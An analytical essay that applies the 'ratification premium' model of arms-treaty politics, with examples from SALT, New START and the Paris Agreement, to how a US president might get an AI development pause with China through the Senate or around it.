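In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) offer an explanation for why Democratic presidents find arms treaties harder to pass. The president knows a good deal about whether the rival country will keep its word, but most senators don't. They have to judge this partly from the president's decision to sign, and how much they can infer from that decision depends on who the president is.

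In the model, a person values an outcome at (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is the share of its resources the United States spends on arms and *r* is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

Suppose both countries spend 0.25, and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. A rival that cheats stays at 0.25. With invented values of *g*, the outcomes are worth this much to three people:

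| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish president (*g* = 1.44) | 1.470 | 1.570 | 1.390 |
| Wavering senator (*g* = 1) | 1.250 | 1.350 | 1.225 |
| Dovish president (*g* = 0.64) | 1.070 | 1.170 | 1.090 |

The hawk would sign only if the rival was going to comply, so the senator can infer from the hawk's signature that the deal is safe. The dove wants to spend less on arms anyway and prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, so the senator learns nothing about compliance from the dove's signature. In this example, the senator should vote yes if the chance of compliance is above 20 percent. A senator who starts out thinking it is 10 percent will approve the hawk's treaty and reject an identical one from the dove.

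Party conflict makes it even harder for a dove to get a treaty ratified. If the senator also gains 0.05 from handing the president a defeat, the dove's treaty needs a 60 percent chance of compliance to pass, up from 20 percent. The hawk's treaty still passes because the hawk's signature has removed the senator's doubt about compliance. Kreps and colleagues conclude that polarization harms arms control in general and Democratic presidents' treaties in particular.

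A dovish president can get around the problem by winning over an *endorser*, a hawkish senator who specializes in defense and whom other senators trust. Endorsers usually want something in return, most often more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is informative even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because the endorser would demand far more to support a deal with a country that would cheat. The extra cost of getting the endorsement is the *ratification premium*.

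In 1972, the Senate approved Richard Nixon's first arms limitation agreements with the Soviet Union 88 to 2. Nixon had promised the military new submarines and bombers, which Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". To pass the second agreement in 1979, Jimmy Carter needed Sam Nunn, a hawkish Georgia Democrat who wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 percent, and that December he moved to about 4, nearly meeting Nunn's demand. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside. One historian of the episode thinks it would have passed if the Senate had voted in August.

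### What New START cost

George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty with Russia passed 95 to 0 in 2003, although it had no inspection system of its own. Barack Obama's New START made similar cuts and included inspections. Obama offered $80 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex, then raised the offer to $85 billion. His administration contacted Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican whose lead others were following, at least 30 times. Kyl refused in November 2010, just after Republicans had made large gains in the midterms. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama turned to another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, who voted for the treaty along with 12 other Republicans.

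To win the votes, Obama also had to accept conditions that the Senate attached to the treaty. According to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), he had to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the country's nuclear bombers, missiles and submarines, seek full funding for two nuclear facilities, and keep developing missile defenses. About 14 months later, his administration postponed one of the two facilities, which gave Republicans a reason to be warier of such promises.

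The two treaties are not perfectly comparable, because Russia invaded Georgia between the votes and the new inspection rules gave senators more to object to. But the difference between 95–0 and 71–26 is large, and the treaties' terms alone don't seem to explain it.

On AI, Sanders is a dove in this sense. His bill would pause American development whether or not China paused too, so a wavering Republican could not infer from his support for a treaty that China would comply. Democrats would need an endorser with a reputation for toughness on China and some knowledge of AI. They could ask Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI working group in 2023 and voted for Kigali. In return, they might have to offer tighter controls on chip exports or money for cyber defense. They couldn't offer a broad exemption for military AI without defeating the purpose of the pause.

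A president would probably have to concede more to win Senate votes for an AI treaty than for New START. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups lobby on arms control, whereas many lobby on trade, which gives a president more people to satisfy. Senators could also bargain quietly over New START because few voters were following it. In a Pew survey just before the vote, 83 percent had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Both AI companies and the public would pay attention to a treaty that stopped the development of more powerful AI.

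### Treaties that never get a vote

Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that Obama, in his first three years, used executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but treaties far less often. In *Dysfunctional Diplomacy*, Peake describes this as part of a longer decline in treaty use, as presidents increasingly make international agreements on their own rather than through the Senate.

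Senators can block even treaties that few people outside Washington have heard of. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held up a group of routine tax treaties for most of the 2010s over financial privacy. In December 2012, the Senate rejected a convention on the rights of disabled people that was modeled on a law signed by a Republican president, George H. W. Bush. The convention got 61 of the 66 votes it needed, and all 38 votes against it came from Republicans.

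Treaties don't expire at the end of a Congress as bills do, so the Senate can leave one pending for decades, as it has with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI treaty could not wait nearly as long, because its limits would soon be out of date.

### Would a Republican president's treaty cost less?

If Kreps and colleagues are right, a Republican president could get an AI treaty through the Senate more easily than a Democrat could. Democrats have voted almost unanimously for arms treaties regardless of which party's president signed them, while Republicans have given much more support to treaties negotiated by their own presidents. Clinton's test ban treaty got 7 percent of Republican votes and Obama's New START got a third, while George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty got all of them.

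George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but nearly half of Republican senators opposed it when Clinton asked for their approval in 1997. Clinton also had to accept a reorganization of foreign policy agencies that Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had long wanted. Helms then let the treaty out of committee but still voted against it. The president who asks for the vote may matter as much as the one who signed, so a treaty that Trump signed late in 2028 and left to a Democratic successor might lose much of the advantage of a Republican signature.

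Democrats might also be reluctant to give Trump a victory, but some evidence suggests they would still give him one. In December 2019, the House passed his trade agreement with Mexico and Canada by 385 to 41, the day after it impeached him. Democrats had won stronger labor rules in return.

A president can also be too hawkish to sign anything. In the model, an extreme hawk won't accept even the smallest cut the rival demands. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) examines two distrustful countries that test each other over two rounds, and finds that cooperation has the best prospects under a moderate hawk. Voters may suspect a dove of naivety, and an extreme hawk doesn't want the deal. Trump, who has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins overall, may be too hawkish on AI for the theory to help.

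Hawks may also get less cooperation from other countries. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* reports survey experiments in which Americans were more willing to cooperate with a conciliatory foreign leader known as a dove than with one known as a hawk. The experiments tested only Americans, so Chinese officials might react differently. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a rival has reason to concede more to a dove who faces hawkish opponents at home, because the next leader could be harder to deal with. A Democratic president might therefore get better terms from Xi but have more trouble winning Senate approval for them.

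Republican presidents have left treaties that earlier Republican presidents signed, which is a further reason for caution. Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. Reagan signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 1987, which the Senate approved 93 to 5, and Trump left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Trump also left the Open Skies Treaty, which the elder Bush had signed. None of these exits needed a vote in Congress. Democratic presidents have also left treaties without a vote, as Carter did when he ended the defense treaty with Taiwan.

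So a later Republican president can withdraw from a treaty even if a Republican signed it and a huge Senate majority approved it. Still, the two missile treaties lasted about 30 years each, longer than many advocates think a pause would need to last. But no group of companies stood to make a fortune the day those treaties ended, whereas AI companies would when a pause ended.

The Senate could try to make an AI treaty harder for a president to leave. In 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids a president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Senators could attach a similar condition to the treaty, though no court has decided whether such limits are constitutional.

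New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty that limits the American and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals. Biden and Vladimir Putin had extended it for five years in 2021, without a Senate vote, as the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but when the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. The modernization program that helped win Republican votes for the treaty continues. China, whose agreement matters most on AI, has never accepted a treaty limit on the number of its nuclear weapons.

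### Going around the Senate

A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an *executive agreement*, which rests on powers the president already has. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way. To keep it from needing the Senate, his negotiators made sure that countries' emissions targets were not legally binding. At the last minute, they had one "shall" changed to "should". The agreement was then as easy to leave as to join:

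| Date | What took effect | President responsible |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Paris Agreement, with the United States in it | Obama |
| November 2020 | First American exit | Trump |
| February 2021 | Return | Biden |
| January 2026 | Second exit | Trump |

The first exit took more than three years because the agreement's rules delayed it, and the second took one year. An AI agreement could also require a long notice period, but a president who had announced an exit would have little reason to enforce the limits in the meantime.

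An executive agreement would also do little by itself to stop private companies. Obama could use the Clean Air Act to regulate power plants, but a president who promised China an AI pause would need a statute that allowed the government to limit training. Companies would challenge any attempt to read that power into an older law.

The other route is a *congressional-executive agreement*, which both chambers approve as an ordinary law. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate this way in 1993 by 61 to 38, which would have been too few votes for a treaty. More Republicans than Democrats voted for it, although President Clinton was a Democrat. Congress had agreed in advance to limit debate and allow no amendments, so opponents couldn't filibuster. Congress could set up the same procedure for an AI agreement, but the law creating it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

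This route looks better for a pause than a treaty does. A treaty would probably need a law to carry it out anyway, so the two-thirds vote would be an extra hurdle. Combining the agreement and the law would cut the number of Republican senators needed next year from 11 to four. It would also be more durable than an executive agreement, because if a president withdrew from the international deal, the domestic law would stay in force unless Congress repealed it. The drawback is that a majority of the House has to agree.

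Foreign governments know that an agreement made without Congress's approval may not outlast the president who made it. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel any nuclear deal that Congress had not approved. Obama made the deal without Congress's approval, and Trump left it in 2018. If Trump made an AI agreement with Xi on his own authority in 2027, Xi would have to consider that it might last only until Trump's term ends in January 2029, and that any data centers China had closed to comply would take time to reopen.
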